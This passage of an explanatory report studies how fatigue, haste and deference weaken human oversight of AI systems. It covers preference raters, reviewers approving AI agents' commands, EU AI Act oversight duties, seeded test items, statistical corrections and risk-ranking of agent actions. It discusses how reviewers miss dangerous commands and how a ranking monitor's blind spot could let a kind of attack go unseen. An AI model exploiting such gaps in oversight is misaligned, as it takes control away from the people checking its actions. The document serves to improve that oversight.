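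The experiment gave extra time only to some participants, who discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading it. This didn't improve their accuracy, which stayed at about 62–63%. Combining separate votes, with more weight on confident ones, produced 65.3% accuracy, the best result for human judges. A developer with several tired judges might therefore get more accurate judgments by combining their separate votes than by keeping them in a meeting.

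### Less work, or less judgment?

People who have help from an AI may spend their effort where it matters, or they may stop making an effort. An experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gives some idea of which happens. They paid 192 people £18.16 each to answer four questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed on their own, then questioned a language model, then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The model's own answer was right on three of the four questions for every participant.

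The main task took a median of 29 minutes, about seven per question. Participants also spent roughly 18 minutes on training beforehand and another 18 on tests afterwards. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying its answers.

The average doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error. Participants got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's own answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues found that in 40 of the 72, participants had caught the model in a contradiction or worked out the answer from what it told them. Their own scrutiny therefore corrected about one in five of the model's wrong answers. Participants also rejected roughly 18% of the model's right answers.

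The next table compares these participants with two imaginary judges, one who always agrees with the model and one who is careful on half the questions and agrees without thinking on the rest.

| Judge | Correct when the model is right | Correct when the model is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 82% | 38% | 71% |
| Careful half the time | About 91% | 19% | 73% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 0% | 75% |

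A judge who deferred more as she tired would therefore score higher, even if she ended up providing no oversight at all. Studies of fatigue in assisted judging have to report accuracy separately for the cases where the assistant is wrong.

Recchia and colleagues found one way to reduce deference. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it, and they moved less towards its preferred answer. Someone who initially gave that answer a 53% chance would typically end at about 77% if they had read both arguments first, compared with 85% if they hadn't. Those who read the arguments first were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. But their overall accuracy wasn't reliably better (73% against 69%), and their probability estimates were worse on average. Reading both arguments also takes more effort,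 which is a drawback if the aim is to help people who have little to spare.

Offering more money made no clear difference. Half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, but only if another AI improved by imitating their questions, and nobody earned it. This is a poor test of whether people try harder when they are paid for correct answers. The researchers also replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question, so the results leave out the most hurried judges, who matter most here.

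In a second study, participants could check a model's answers online, and afterwards they were more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong. Extra time and access to sources can counter haste, but only if people use them to look for mistakes rather than reassurance.

Experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues show that fresh, paid volunteers can gain something from an AI's help but defer to it more than they should. Neither team followed anyone through a working day. Tired people would probably defer more, since agreeing takes less effort, but this is an inference.

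### What European law asks of a reviewer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, the category with the heaviest obligations. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

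The article doesn't mention fatigue, workload or time. It sets no limit on how many decisions one person may review in an hour, and no minimum time for each. A company could give a trained reviewer a stop button and a clear explanation of automation bias, send her a case every ten seconds, and still comply with the article's wording.

A regulator might still object to that. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks and context of use, and a reviewer with ten seconds per case may be unable to oversee anything "effectively". The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough colleagues to share the work, but the law doesn't specify this.

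Requiring reviewers to be aware of automation bias is a weak protection by itself. The interviewee who spoke of a discipline problem knew they were accepting work without checking it. A reviewer can understand the bias and still approve the next case because 300 more are waiting.

Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two inattentive people can still miss most errors. If each had a 13.6% chance of catching an error, as Anthropic's testers did in a very different task, and their mistakes were independent, at least one would catch it 25% of the time. Two people at the end of the same shift would probably do worse, because they would tend to miss the same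 things.

None of this applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a European Union amending law of July 2026, postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing product safety rules. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A general coding agent on a developer's laptop would probably not count as high-risk, so the law may not cover the permission prompts that people approve most often.

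The delay was partly due to missing technical standards, which are supposed to turn the general duties into requirements that a company can check. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. The rest were in development, so their drafters could still specify how much one reviewer can be expected to check.

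## Detecting the effects in data

A developer can't tell from a finished set of labels whether tired, hurried or frightened people produced it. Someone has to plan ahead to record working conditions and add test items. Even then, most tests only show that judgments changed, and finding out why usually requires an experiment.

### What to record

| Record | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Evaluator identifier, which can be a code | To compare people with themselves |
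| Position of each item in the session | To separate early judgments from late ones |
| Time the item appeared and time of the answer | To measure response times |
| Start and end of each break | To tell rest from slow work |
| Hours and items in the past day and week, on all projects | To measure tiredness that builds up between sessions |
| Distressing items seen recently | To look for strain carried over from them |
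| Version of the guidelines, the interface and the AI model | To avoid mistaking a change in the task for a change in the person |
| Deadline, timer and pay rule | To identify time pressure and perceived threat |

Many logs record only when each answer was given, so a four-minute gap could mean a long item or a break. Results can also depend on how a session is defined. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, studied airport baggage screeners and merged sessions less than two minutes apart, while the study of Bing judges allowed gaps of up to an hour. A rater who takes a ten-minute break every hour has worked several short sessions by the first rule and one long session by the second. An analyst who has the raw times can try both definitions.

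Exposure to distressing material is harder to record because people differ in what upsets them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest approximating it by the share of sensitive prompts among those a rater has seen recently. Records from other projects are also important because raters may carry strain over from safety labelling, in which case their preferences should shift after such an assignment. If the strain comes from the preference work itself, their preferences should shift within a session as the share of sensitive prompts rises.

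### What each test can establish

Seeded items are test cases with known answers, placed unannounced among ordinary work. They are the most direct way to measure accuracy. If some are dangerous and others are harmless but look suspicious, an analyst can calculate both a hit rate and a false alarm rate, and use them to tell whether a reviewer has become worse at distinguishing the two kinds or more lenient.

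Seeded items work less well for preference labels, because the developer knows the right answer in advance only if one option is clearly worse, and hurried raters may still get those pairs right. In the drift-diffusion model, halving the decision boundary from 1 to 0.5 reduces accuracy from 99.8% to 95% on an easy pair (a drift of 3), but from 73% to 62% on a close one (a drift of 0.5). A rater could therefore pass nearly every seeded item while her labels on close pairs get much worse.

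Repeated items, the same cases shown again to the same evaluator, don't need a right answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose using them to estimate how much care an annotator takes. In their model, she judges a share η (eta) of the items carefully and guesses on the rest. If q is the chance that she contradicts herself even when she is careful, then

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η(1/2 − q)

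If people contradict themselves on 5% of the repeated items they judge carefully (q = 5%), someone who is careful on 95% of items will repeat her answer 93% of the time, and someone who is careful on 80% will repeat it 86% of the time. About 140 repeated items would give a good chance of telling the two people apart. But the ten participants who repeated their comparisons after three days contradicted themselves 32% of the time. If that rate is normal for careful people, the two figures fall to 67% and 64%, and telling the two people apart would take about 2,400 repeated items.

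Comparing an annotator's labels with an expert's is also difficult when the choices are close. Liu and colleagues calculate that the comparison requires 100 to 500 items per annotator on three of the four public datasets they examined. They expect that repeating items to check an annotator's consistency would work better in most cases. However, their formula assumes that careless people guess at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer would get a perfect consistency score. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about annotators who misread a criterion in the same way every time.

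A rater who sees an item a second time may answer differently because she is more tired by then or because she remembers the item. A developer could separate the two effects by repeating every item after the same number of days, with half the repeats early in a shift and half late.

Random item order keeps difficult or upsetting items from collecting at one end of a session. Any remaining trend probably comes from the evaluator or her surroundings, but practice and time of day can cause a trend just as fatigue can.

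Response times can show that someone sped up, but not that their work got worse. In the study by Buser and colleagues, screeners spent less time on each bag the longer they worked, whether or not they were busy, but they missed more threats over time only when they were busy.

Runs of identical answers need to be compared with the number expected by chance, because a change in the mix of items can also lengthen them, as it may have in the study by Abdulmumin and colleagues. With that study's overall mix of labels, a batch of 500 tweets would contain about eight runs of five or more identical labels by chance. If positive tweets fell from 15% of the batch to 5%, it would contain about 13. An analyst can estimate this baseline for any batch by shuffling its labels many times and counting the runs, provided the tweets were originally in random order.

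A change point is a moment when the pattern of labels shifts abruptly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for change points around shared events, such as new guidelines or a new version of the AI model, and checking whether many raters shift together. If they do, the shifts probably have a common cause, but it may not be strain. New guidelines are meant to change labels, and a new model gives raters different answers to judge. An event that affects the workers without changing the task is more informative. If two vendors do the same work, one cuts its workers' pay, and only that vendor's labels shift, the pay cut is a plausible cause.

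Agreement between raters can't reveal a bias they share. Suppose rested raters are equally likely to choose a long answer or a short one. Two of them will agree half the time. If they are all exhausted, and each has a 65% chance of choosing the short answer, two of them will agree 54.5% of the time, so the agreement score rises even though the labels have become more biased.

### Separating people, items and time

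A mixed-effects model can estimate several of these influences at once. For the probability p that rater r catches the problem in item i, a simple version is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + uᵣ + vᵢ + (β₁ + sᵣ)T + β₂C

T is hours since the session began, and C is days since the project began. uᵣ is the rater's general tendency to catch problems, vᵢ is how easy the item is, and sᵣ is how far the rater's trend over a session differs from the average trend, β₁. The model estimates each β as a single number but treats the u, v and s terms as draws from bell curves, which keeps a rater with only ten labels from getting an extreme estimate.

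If β₁ is −0.2, each hour multiplies the odds of catching a problem by exp(−0.2), or 0.82. A reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous commands at the start of a session would catch 7% after five hours. For preference labels, p could be the probability of choosing the shorter answer.

Buser and colleagues fitted a similar model to the screeners' results. They added terms for workload, time of day and each session, but included none for the item. Time on task and the other measured conditions explained only 1.8% of the variation in whether screeners caught a threat. Differences between screeners explained 9.9%, and differences between one screener's sessions explained 3.4%. An analyst who didn't account for which screeners were on duty could easily mistake a change of staff for a change in alertness.

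The calendar term mattered as well. The study ran for 18 weeks between January and May, and compared 22 screeners who could work for up to an hour at a time with 19 who kept to the usual 20 minutes. Over those months, both groups began to take longer over each bag and to send more bags for a hand search. Because the group with 20-minute sessions changed too, a change in what passengers carried, or in how the airport worked, is a more likely cause than months of long sessions.

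The model can't separate influences that always change together. If everyone starts at nine, five hours into the shift is always two in the afternoon, and no calculation can separate the effect of tiredness from the effect of the time of day. Staggered shifts, like those of the Swedish nurses, avoid this problem.

### What can hide fatigue or imitate it

Improvement from practice can hide the effect of fatigue. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which 71 professional screeners inspected bags for an hour. Their sensitivity rose slightly from the first 20 minutes to the second. If fatigue had lowered it by the same amount over that period, the results would have shown no change.

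The screeners' response criterion also shifted. When one bag in eight contained a threat, they raised fewer false alarms after the first 20 minutes, and when half the bags did, they raised more. The experimenters had told them the proportions beforehand, but the screeners seem to have needed experience to adjust. A straight line therefore describes the start of a session poorly, and the model should allow for a curve.

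Accuracy can rise or fall during a session because the mix of items changes. If a platform serves easy items first, accuracy will fall even if nobody gets tired. The model's item term corrects for this when several raters judge the same item at different points in their sessions. If only one person judges each item, the model can't separate the effect of item difficulty from the effect of fatigue.

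Early departure is harder to correct for. Suppose 100 raters all catch 80% of problems in their first hour. In the second hour, half would still catch 80% and the other half would tire and catch 60%. If everyone stays, the second-hour average is 70%. If three-quarters of the tiring raters leave after the first hour, the average among those who remain is 76%, and if all the tiring raters leave, it is 80%. The rater term doesn't help, because the people who left have no results from the second hour.

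Departures can also look like fatigue in the data. If the best raters finish their quota quickly and leave, the average will fall even though no individual rater has got worse. The rater term does help here, because it compares each rater with their own earlier and later work.

In the airport study, Buser and colleagues found that detection stayed stable at ordinary workloads, but early departures weaken this reassuring result. Screeners in the long-session group could stop whenever they felt tired or unable to concentrate, and they stopped after 35 minutes on average. The results from late in the hour therefore come from people who still felt able to continue.

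### Why the comparison has to be random

These corrections work only for influences the analyst has thought of and recorded. Random assignment also deals with the others. A developer could randomly assign raters to take a break after two hours or not, to have a time limit of ten minutes or thirty, or to work four hours or six. The groups will then differ only by chance in skill, practice, mood and everything else. If their judgments differ by more than chance can explain, the break, time limit or session length caused the difference.

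Comparing people's judgments before and after breaks they choose for themselves doesn't isolate the effect of the break. A rater may take a break because she is tired, because the items have become upsetting, or because her shift leader has gone to lunch, and each of these could also affect her judgments. An accident of scheduling can come close to a real experiment, as with the Swedish nurses, but developers can't count on finding one.

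The analyst has to count people in their assigned groups even if they skip the break or leave early, because otherwise the problem of early departure returns. Collecting a few final test items from anyone who wants to stop would also help. Buser and colleagues randomly assigned screeners to long or ordinary sessions, but the screeners decided how long to continue, so the trend within the long sessions is not an experimental result. The analysis also left out anyone who completed fewer than eight sessions.

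Having each rater work with and without breaks on different days, in random order, makes the comparison more precise because lasting differences between people largely cancel out. But even a perfect experiment would measure only the overall effect of breaks, and any improvement could come from rest, relief from boredom, or returning to the prompt after time away.

### How many test items it takes

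Suppose a developer wants to test whether long sessions cause a decline like the one among Anthropic's testers, who caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% late. The number of seeded items needed in each condition is

n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and m is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 17% and 5%, m is 0.11, the top of the fraction is 1.52 and the bottom is 0.0144, so n is about 106.

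| Change to detect | Items needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| Catch rate falls from 17% to 5% | 106 |
| Catch rate falls from 17% to 11% | 524 |
| Share choosing the shorter answer rises from 50% to 65% | 170 |
| Share choosing the shorter answer rises from 50% to 54.5% | About 1,930 |

Detecting a decline half as large takes about five times as much data. The last two rows use the shift that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk assumed and the smaller one suggested by the data on Swedish nurses. Preference projects collect thousands of labels, so they can detect even the smaller shift. Reviewing an agent's actions is harder to study because every command planted as a test interrupts someone's work.

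One reviewer who saw three seeded commands a week would need about 71 weeks to supply enough items for both conditions. By then she would have more experience and would have learned to expect the tests, and the agent would have changed. Using many reviewers is faster, but the figure of 106 items per condition assumes that the items are independent, and results from the same person tend to be similar. If each reviewer supplies ten items and the correlation between one reviewer's results is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so each condition needs about 200 items from about 20 people.

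### False threats in real luggage

Airports have used seeded items on a large scale for years. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the threat was fictional. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the inserted image. Airports use TIP to measure how well screeners detect threats and to counter the low-prevalence effect.

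TIP has produced some of the best field evidence on the effects of time on task. In a study by Meuter and Lacherez, cited by Buser and colleagues, screeners' hit rate was stable over 30 minutes when they worked at a slow pace. When they inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Buser and colleagues' own study used longer sessions, and the hit rate again declined only under a heavy workload. Screeners in its long-session group each saw an average of 287 fictional threats in about four months, far more than the reviewer who sees three a week.

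In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined how good a measure TIP is, using 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. They calculated its reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. In the first six months, 93 threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable for decisions about individuals, required 357 threats.

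By the last six months, these numbers had risen to 189 and 728. By then, most screeners were catching nearly all the fictional threats, which made it harder to distinguish one screener's performance from another's. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the stock of images.

The study also compared TIP scores with covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with a TIP hit rate one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of passing a covert test. Across all screeners, the detection rate was 79% for real items, lower than for fictional ones. TIP scores can therefore identify better screeners and track changes over time, but they overstate the share of real threats that screeners would catch.

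Some fictional threats are easy to spot because they look artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 TIP images and found that poor alignment, which affects about one image in six, made threats easier to detect. They estimate that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%, so the problem is fairly minor.

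A similar system for AI agents would occasionally show a fake dangerous command in a permission prompt, reveal the test after the user decides, and then show the real command. It would need new examples regularly, or users would learn to recognise them. It should also include harmless commands that look alarming, to measure false alarms. The airport's TIP system couldn't measure these because screeners also reject bags for other reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. Its data therefore can't distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a change in criterion.

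Seeding can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a simulation of video surveillance in which people missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, but 25% when threats were more frequent. Frequent tests might therefore help a reviewer miss less, but her score would then overstate how well she would do without them. Buser and colleagues also mention that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system has told them that it contains no fictional threat.

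### Asking people, and watching them

Asking evaluators whether they are tired is the simplest way to find out, but their answers don't reliably track their performance. In the laboratory experiment that Buser describes, one group of screeners worked for an hour without a break and the other took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. The group without breaks reported more distress but detected threats just as well. At the airport, screeners in the long-session group felt more engaged than the others and reported no more distress, but they missed more threats as busy sessions went on.

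Their reports matched their willingness to continue more closely. Fifteen screeners from the long-session group said the work became difficult after about 39 minutes and the ideal session was about 32 minutes, close to the 35 minutes the group worked on average. Asking evaluators how they feel may therefore be a reasonable way to decide when to offer a break, but it is a poor way to decide which labels to trust. Asking also interrupts the work, which might briefly restore a bored evaluator's attention.

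Physiological measures don't depend on what people are willing to admit, but heart rate, pupil size and stress hormones mostly reflect arousal, not perceived threat. High cortisol doesn't necessarily mean poor judgment either, since the police officers in the shooting simulation made fewer errors if their cortisol rose more. A camera that detects drooping eyelids might identify a rater who is falling asleep, but not one who is awake and skimming. An employer should test any such device against seeded items to see whether it predicts mistakes in the evaluators' own work.

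Measuring people's state can also make it worse, especially if the results have consequences. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores. A rater who could lose work because of measurements of her eyelids or her answers to an hourly questionnaire has reason to worry, and to say that she feels fine. Raters could game even the self-consistency check. Liu and colleagues analyse contracts that tie pay to its results, and a rater on such a contract could protect her income by always choosing the longer answer.

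A developer could measure how much harm the monitoring does by randomly assigning raters to two groups. Test scores would affect future work for the first group, while only researchers would see the second group's scores. If the first group did worse on seeded items or began to avoid unusual judgments, the monitoring would be a source of error in the labels.

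## Preventing and correcting the effects

The easiest protection is to arrange the work so that a change in the evaluators can't be mistaken for a difference between AI systems. Suppose raters score all of system A's outputs in their first hour and all of system B's in their fourth. If scores rise by 1.09 points an hour, as they did among the Bing judges, B will score about 3.3 points higher even if the two systems are equally good, and two versions of a search engine typically differ by no more than that.

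Random interleaving, or mixing the outputs of both systems in random order, removes this gap on average because the drift raises both scores equally. It works better in small blocks, such as five outputs from each system in every ten items, because a rater who leaves early will still have judged about the same number from each system.

Interleaving doesn't remove the drift itself, so over a four-hour session both averages still end up about 2.2 points higher than they would have been at the start. This doesn't matter to a developer choosing between A and B, but it does to one who releases any system that scores above 70. Interleaving also can't help if tiredness affects the two systems' scores differently. If rested raters put A four points ahead because of details late in its answers, and tired raters, who skim, score the two equally, an even mix of the two groups will show A only two points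 ahead.

### Breaks and shorter sessions

In a test on online workers, breaks affected how long people stayed more than how well they worked. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, gave each person enough work for at least an hour on one of three tasks: rating Wikipedia articles, matching database entries or identifying what was in an image. Some workers occasionally got a comic to read, some occasionally got a game in which they could gamble part of their earnings at fair odds, and some got no breaks. Each combination of task and break had 30 workers.

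The comic kept people working longer on the articles and the database entries. The game did so only on the articles, and it drove people away from the quick image task. Accuracy improved slightly overall, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant, and with groups this small, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015) studied diversions for crowd workers in *And Now for Something Completely Different*. *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, a reader's notes on the paper, explains that the study counted workers as engaged if they stayed, since they could have left. Staying is a reasonable measure of engagement but a poor measure of data quality, because a diversion that keeps a tired worker working for another hour could add bad labels.

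*Effectiveness of micro-breaks at work* (2023), a meta-analysis by Albulescu and colleagues, reports that short breaks made people more energetic and less tired. The breaks improved performance on clerical and creative tasks but not on mentally demanding ones, and longer breaks helped performance more. Comparing two long answers about drug interactions is mentally demanding, so a 30-second break to read a comic probably isn't enough to improve performance. Airport screeners who rested for ten minutes after every 20 minutes of work felt better, but even they didn't detect more threats.

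The best evidence that breaks improve performance still comes from tasks like Mackworth's clock, where half an hour's rest completely restored detection. Developers therefore have a good reason to schedule breaks for people who watch agents in real time. Breaks may not improve preference labels much, but the raters' comfort is reason enough to offer them.

Slowing the pace of work might help as much as shortening sessions, since the airport screeners missed more threats over time only when they were busy. Another option is to split the work into smaller pieces. *Break It Down* (2015) found that this made arithmetic, sorting and transcription take longer but improved the results. A rater could check an answer's facts and its clarity in separate steps, though someone would still have to judge the answer as a whole.

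### Variety and rotation

Variety should relieve boredom, but switching between tasks can disrupt the work. *Diminished Control in Crowdsourcing* (2016) reports that crowd workers switched to other tasks every five minutes on average, with some signs that more frequent switching made their work worse. Changing tasks every hour or so is probably a better compromise than changing every few items.

The evidence for breaking up distressing work is much stronger, although it concerns quitting rather than accuracy. In *Time*, researchers describe five years of data on more than 14,000 volunteer crisis counsellors. The counsellors' organisation assigned conversations at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of the assignments from differences between volunteers. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *A simple intervention that can reduce employee turnover*, long streaks of hard conversations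 made volunteers 22% to 110% more likely to quit.

Random order can still put several distressing items in a row by chance. If 30% of items are distressing, roughly 40% of shuffled 100-item sessions will contain a streak of at least four. A developer can reshuffle whenever this happens, and comparisons between AI systems will stay fair as long as the decision to reshuffle doesn't depend on which system produced each item.

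Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks for people who oversee agents, alternating between work with and without AI assistance, and dividing long tasks into shifts for several people. They also suggest giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss a planted error. They don't test these measures. A single miss is weak evidence that someone needs a break, because a rested reviewer who catches 84% of errors misses about one in six. Under this rule, the average tester in Anthropic's experiment would be on break or in retraining almost all the time.

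### Deadlines, pay and the option to abstain

The evidence for looser deadlines comes mostly from other kinds of decisions. In a study of choices among gambles, students mainly sped up when they had 25 seconds, but with 15 seconds they also became more selective about what they looked at. Even a modest extension might therefore help a rater who has started to skip things.

A time limit should at least depend on the length of the item. Two 600-word answers take five minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A rater with a three-minute limit would have to skim or leave 40% of the text unread, no matter how motivated she was.

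Changing how raters are paid could reduce the incentive to rush. In a theoretical model, Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for passing a quality threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Both fall short of an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful each rater is. If the model's large-sample results hold at these sizes, checking 400 items per rater instead of 100 would cut the shortfall to a quarter of its size under steadily rising pay, but only to about 44% under the bonus. Steadily rising pay may also be less threatening, because one item can't decide whether a rater gets the whole bonus.

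In the model, raters can choose how careful to be, but exhausted raters may not be able to. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, yet the Bing judges were paid hourly and their scores still drifted. Stricter standards didn't make the Mechanical Turk workers noticeably more accurate either, and many quit.

An option to abstain could keep guesses out of the data. In the earlier example, a rater who flipped a coin on one comparison in five reduced the better answer's share from 73% to 68%. If she abstained on exactly those comparisons, the share would return to 73%, but the developer would lose a fifth of the labels. She may not know when she is guessing, though, or she may abstain whenever the answers are long. If she is paid per item, choosing "can't tell" also becomes the quickest way to earn money. The developer could limit these problems by sending skipped items to other raters and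 watching for people who skip unusually often. When a reviewer of an agent's actions abstains, the action has to wait, because otherwise abstaining would have the same effect as approving.

### Tracking accuracy over time

Once the labels exist, an analyst can try to work out which ones to trust. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, treat each annotator's accuracy as a hidden quantity that changes a little at each step:

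accuracy now = accuracy before + small random change

One method keeps many guesses about an annotator's current accuracy, adjusts them slightly at each step, and gives more weight to those that best explain her latest labels. Suppose she is equally likely to be 90% or 60% accurate, and she contradicts a consensus that is right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, she would do this 14% of the time if she is 90% accurate and 41% of the time if she is 60% accurate. The probability that she is 90% accurate therefore falls from 50% to about 25%. Three agreements in a row would bring it back to about 50%.

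Donmez and colleagues also use these estimates to decide whom to ask next. The method produced better labels than asking everyone and taking a majority vote, and it tracked annotators' true accuracy quite well without needing known answers. However, it assumes that each item has one right answer and that accuracy changes in a simple way, which real workers' records don't always support. It would also work poorly if everyone got tired at once, because a shared bias would shift the consensus.

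Seeded items can reveal a shared bias, but they have to be spread through the work, because a test at the start can't show how someone will perform hours later. In *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, Jung and Lease (2015) tried to predict whether 49 people rating web pages would get their next item right. With fewer than 25 known answers per person, checking people periodically tended to give better predictions than using all the known answers at the start.

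Preference labels are harder to correct because a rater who often disagrees with others may want something different. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer short answers and 20% prefer answers with warnings, and that everyone picks their preferred kind 90% of the time. Short answers win 74% of the comparisons. If the developer removes the raters who usually disagree with the majority, the whole minority is removed and short answers win 90%. The difference between the scores a reward model learns to give the two kinds of answer rises from 1.0 to 2.2.

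Filtering by self-consistency would be fairer in this example, because both groups would repeat their own choices 82% of the time. It could still remove a minority view if the people who hold it are less consistent, perhaps because they are working in a second language or find the questions harder to settle. It is safer to compare each rater with herself and give less weight to her late labels if they have become less reliable, so that her views still count.

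### What response times can recover

A different kind of correction uses the time people take to choose. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) starts from the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary. If a choice counts as +1 for answer A and −1 for answer B, the model implies that

drift / boundary = average choice / average decision time

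Response times are most useful when nearly everyone agrees. In a drift-diffusion model with a boundary of 1, people choose the better answer 98.2% of the time at a drift of 2 and 99.8% at a drift of 3, so a small sample of choices can hardly distinguish the two drifts. But the average decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.33 units. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times made it easier to identify a person's favorite option in a fixed amount of time. Response times added little information about close choices.

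Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis extend the idea to reward models, including neural networks, in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025). The true average time for each pair is unknown, so they designed a training method in which small errors in estimating it have little effect on the learned scores. The method did better than training on choices alone in tests that included image preferences. It assumes everyone has the same reward function, and the main analysis fixes the boundary at 1.

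A fixed boundary is a bad assumption for people in a hurry. The table shows what an analyst would infer from the earlier examples of two answers about mixing medicines if they assumed that everyone's boundary is 1. Positive numbers favour answer A, which includes the warning.

| Rater | Actual boundary | Actual drift | Inferred from choices alone | Inferred from choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
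| Careful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hurried | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Hurried, judges by fluency | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

Estimates based on choices alone make the hurried rater's preference look half as strong as it is, while the formula that includes response times makes it look twice as strong. These errors would only change the scale of the scores if every rater always had the same boundary, which is the amount of evidence a rater needs before choosing. But if raters start to rush late in a shift, the formula with response times will treat their hasty choices as their strongest preferences.

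With enough data, an analyst could correct this by estimating the boundary separately for each hour. Multiplying the two inferred values in the hurried rater's row gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the square of her true drift. But this requires separating decision time from reading time. The 2024 paper assumes that the time people need to take in a question is constant and known, although its tests suggest that not knowing it does little harm. Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks this time may depend on the text. Someone comparing two long answers also forms an opinion while reading, so it may not be possible to separate the two times cleanly.

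The last row shows a more serious problem. Even a perfect correction would give a drift of −0.2, which is that rater's real preference given what she read. She never saw the warning, so her choices and response times contain no information about how she would have judged it. A model of her changing accuracy could reduce the weight of her label, but getting the missing judgment would require her to reread the answer or someone else to read it.

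Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) also covers other models of decision-making, and points out that researchers can often use timestamps to recover response times from experiments that weren't designed to study them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times to adapt to different types of people, but its model fixes the boundaries at the same distance for all of them.

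*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives each rater their own drift and estimates the average, so strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose 60% of raters are tired and have a drift of 0.8 towards a short answer, while 40% are rested and have a drift of 2 towards an answer with a warning. The short answer wins 51% of the votes, but the average drift is 0.32 towards the answer with the warning, which is the better result here. But if the tired raters have also halved their boundary and the analyst doesn't know it, their preferences look twice as strong and the estimated average favours the short answer.

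### Review as a limited budget

Later corrections do little to help someone approving an agent's actions, because the agent may already have done damage, such as deleting a database. It makes more sense to decide in advance what deserves the reviewer's attention.

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A reviewer who checks all 200 catches 40% of the dangerous ones, or 4. If software ranks the actions by risk and she checks only the top 50, she might see 8 of the 10 and, with more time for each, catch 60% of those, or 4.8. The advantage in this illustrative example is small, and it disappears if she catches only 50% of the dangerous actions she sees, or if the software puts only 6 of them in the top 50. If the 50 actions were chosen at random, she would see 2.5 dangerous ones on average and, at the 60% rate, catch 1.5.

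Detection may improve because dangerous actions are more common on the short list, rather than because reviewers are less tired. Dangerous actions make up 5% of the full list but 16% of the short one, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. In the earlier bell-curve model, a reviewer with d′ = 2 who sets her criterion to minimise errors would catch 32% of the dangerous actions on the full list and 57% on the short one, with no change in alertness. This assumes that the dangerous actions near the top are no harder to judge than the others.

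However, nobody looks at the other 150 actions, two of which are dangerous. If the ranking software consistently ranks one kind of attack too low, the reviewer will never see it. Giving her a few of those 150 actions, chosen at random, would eventually reveal the problem, but ten a day would include a dangerous one only about once a week.

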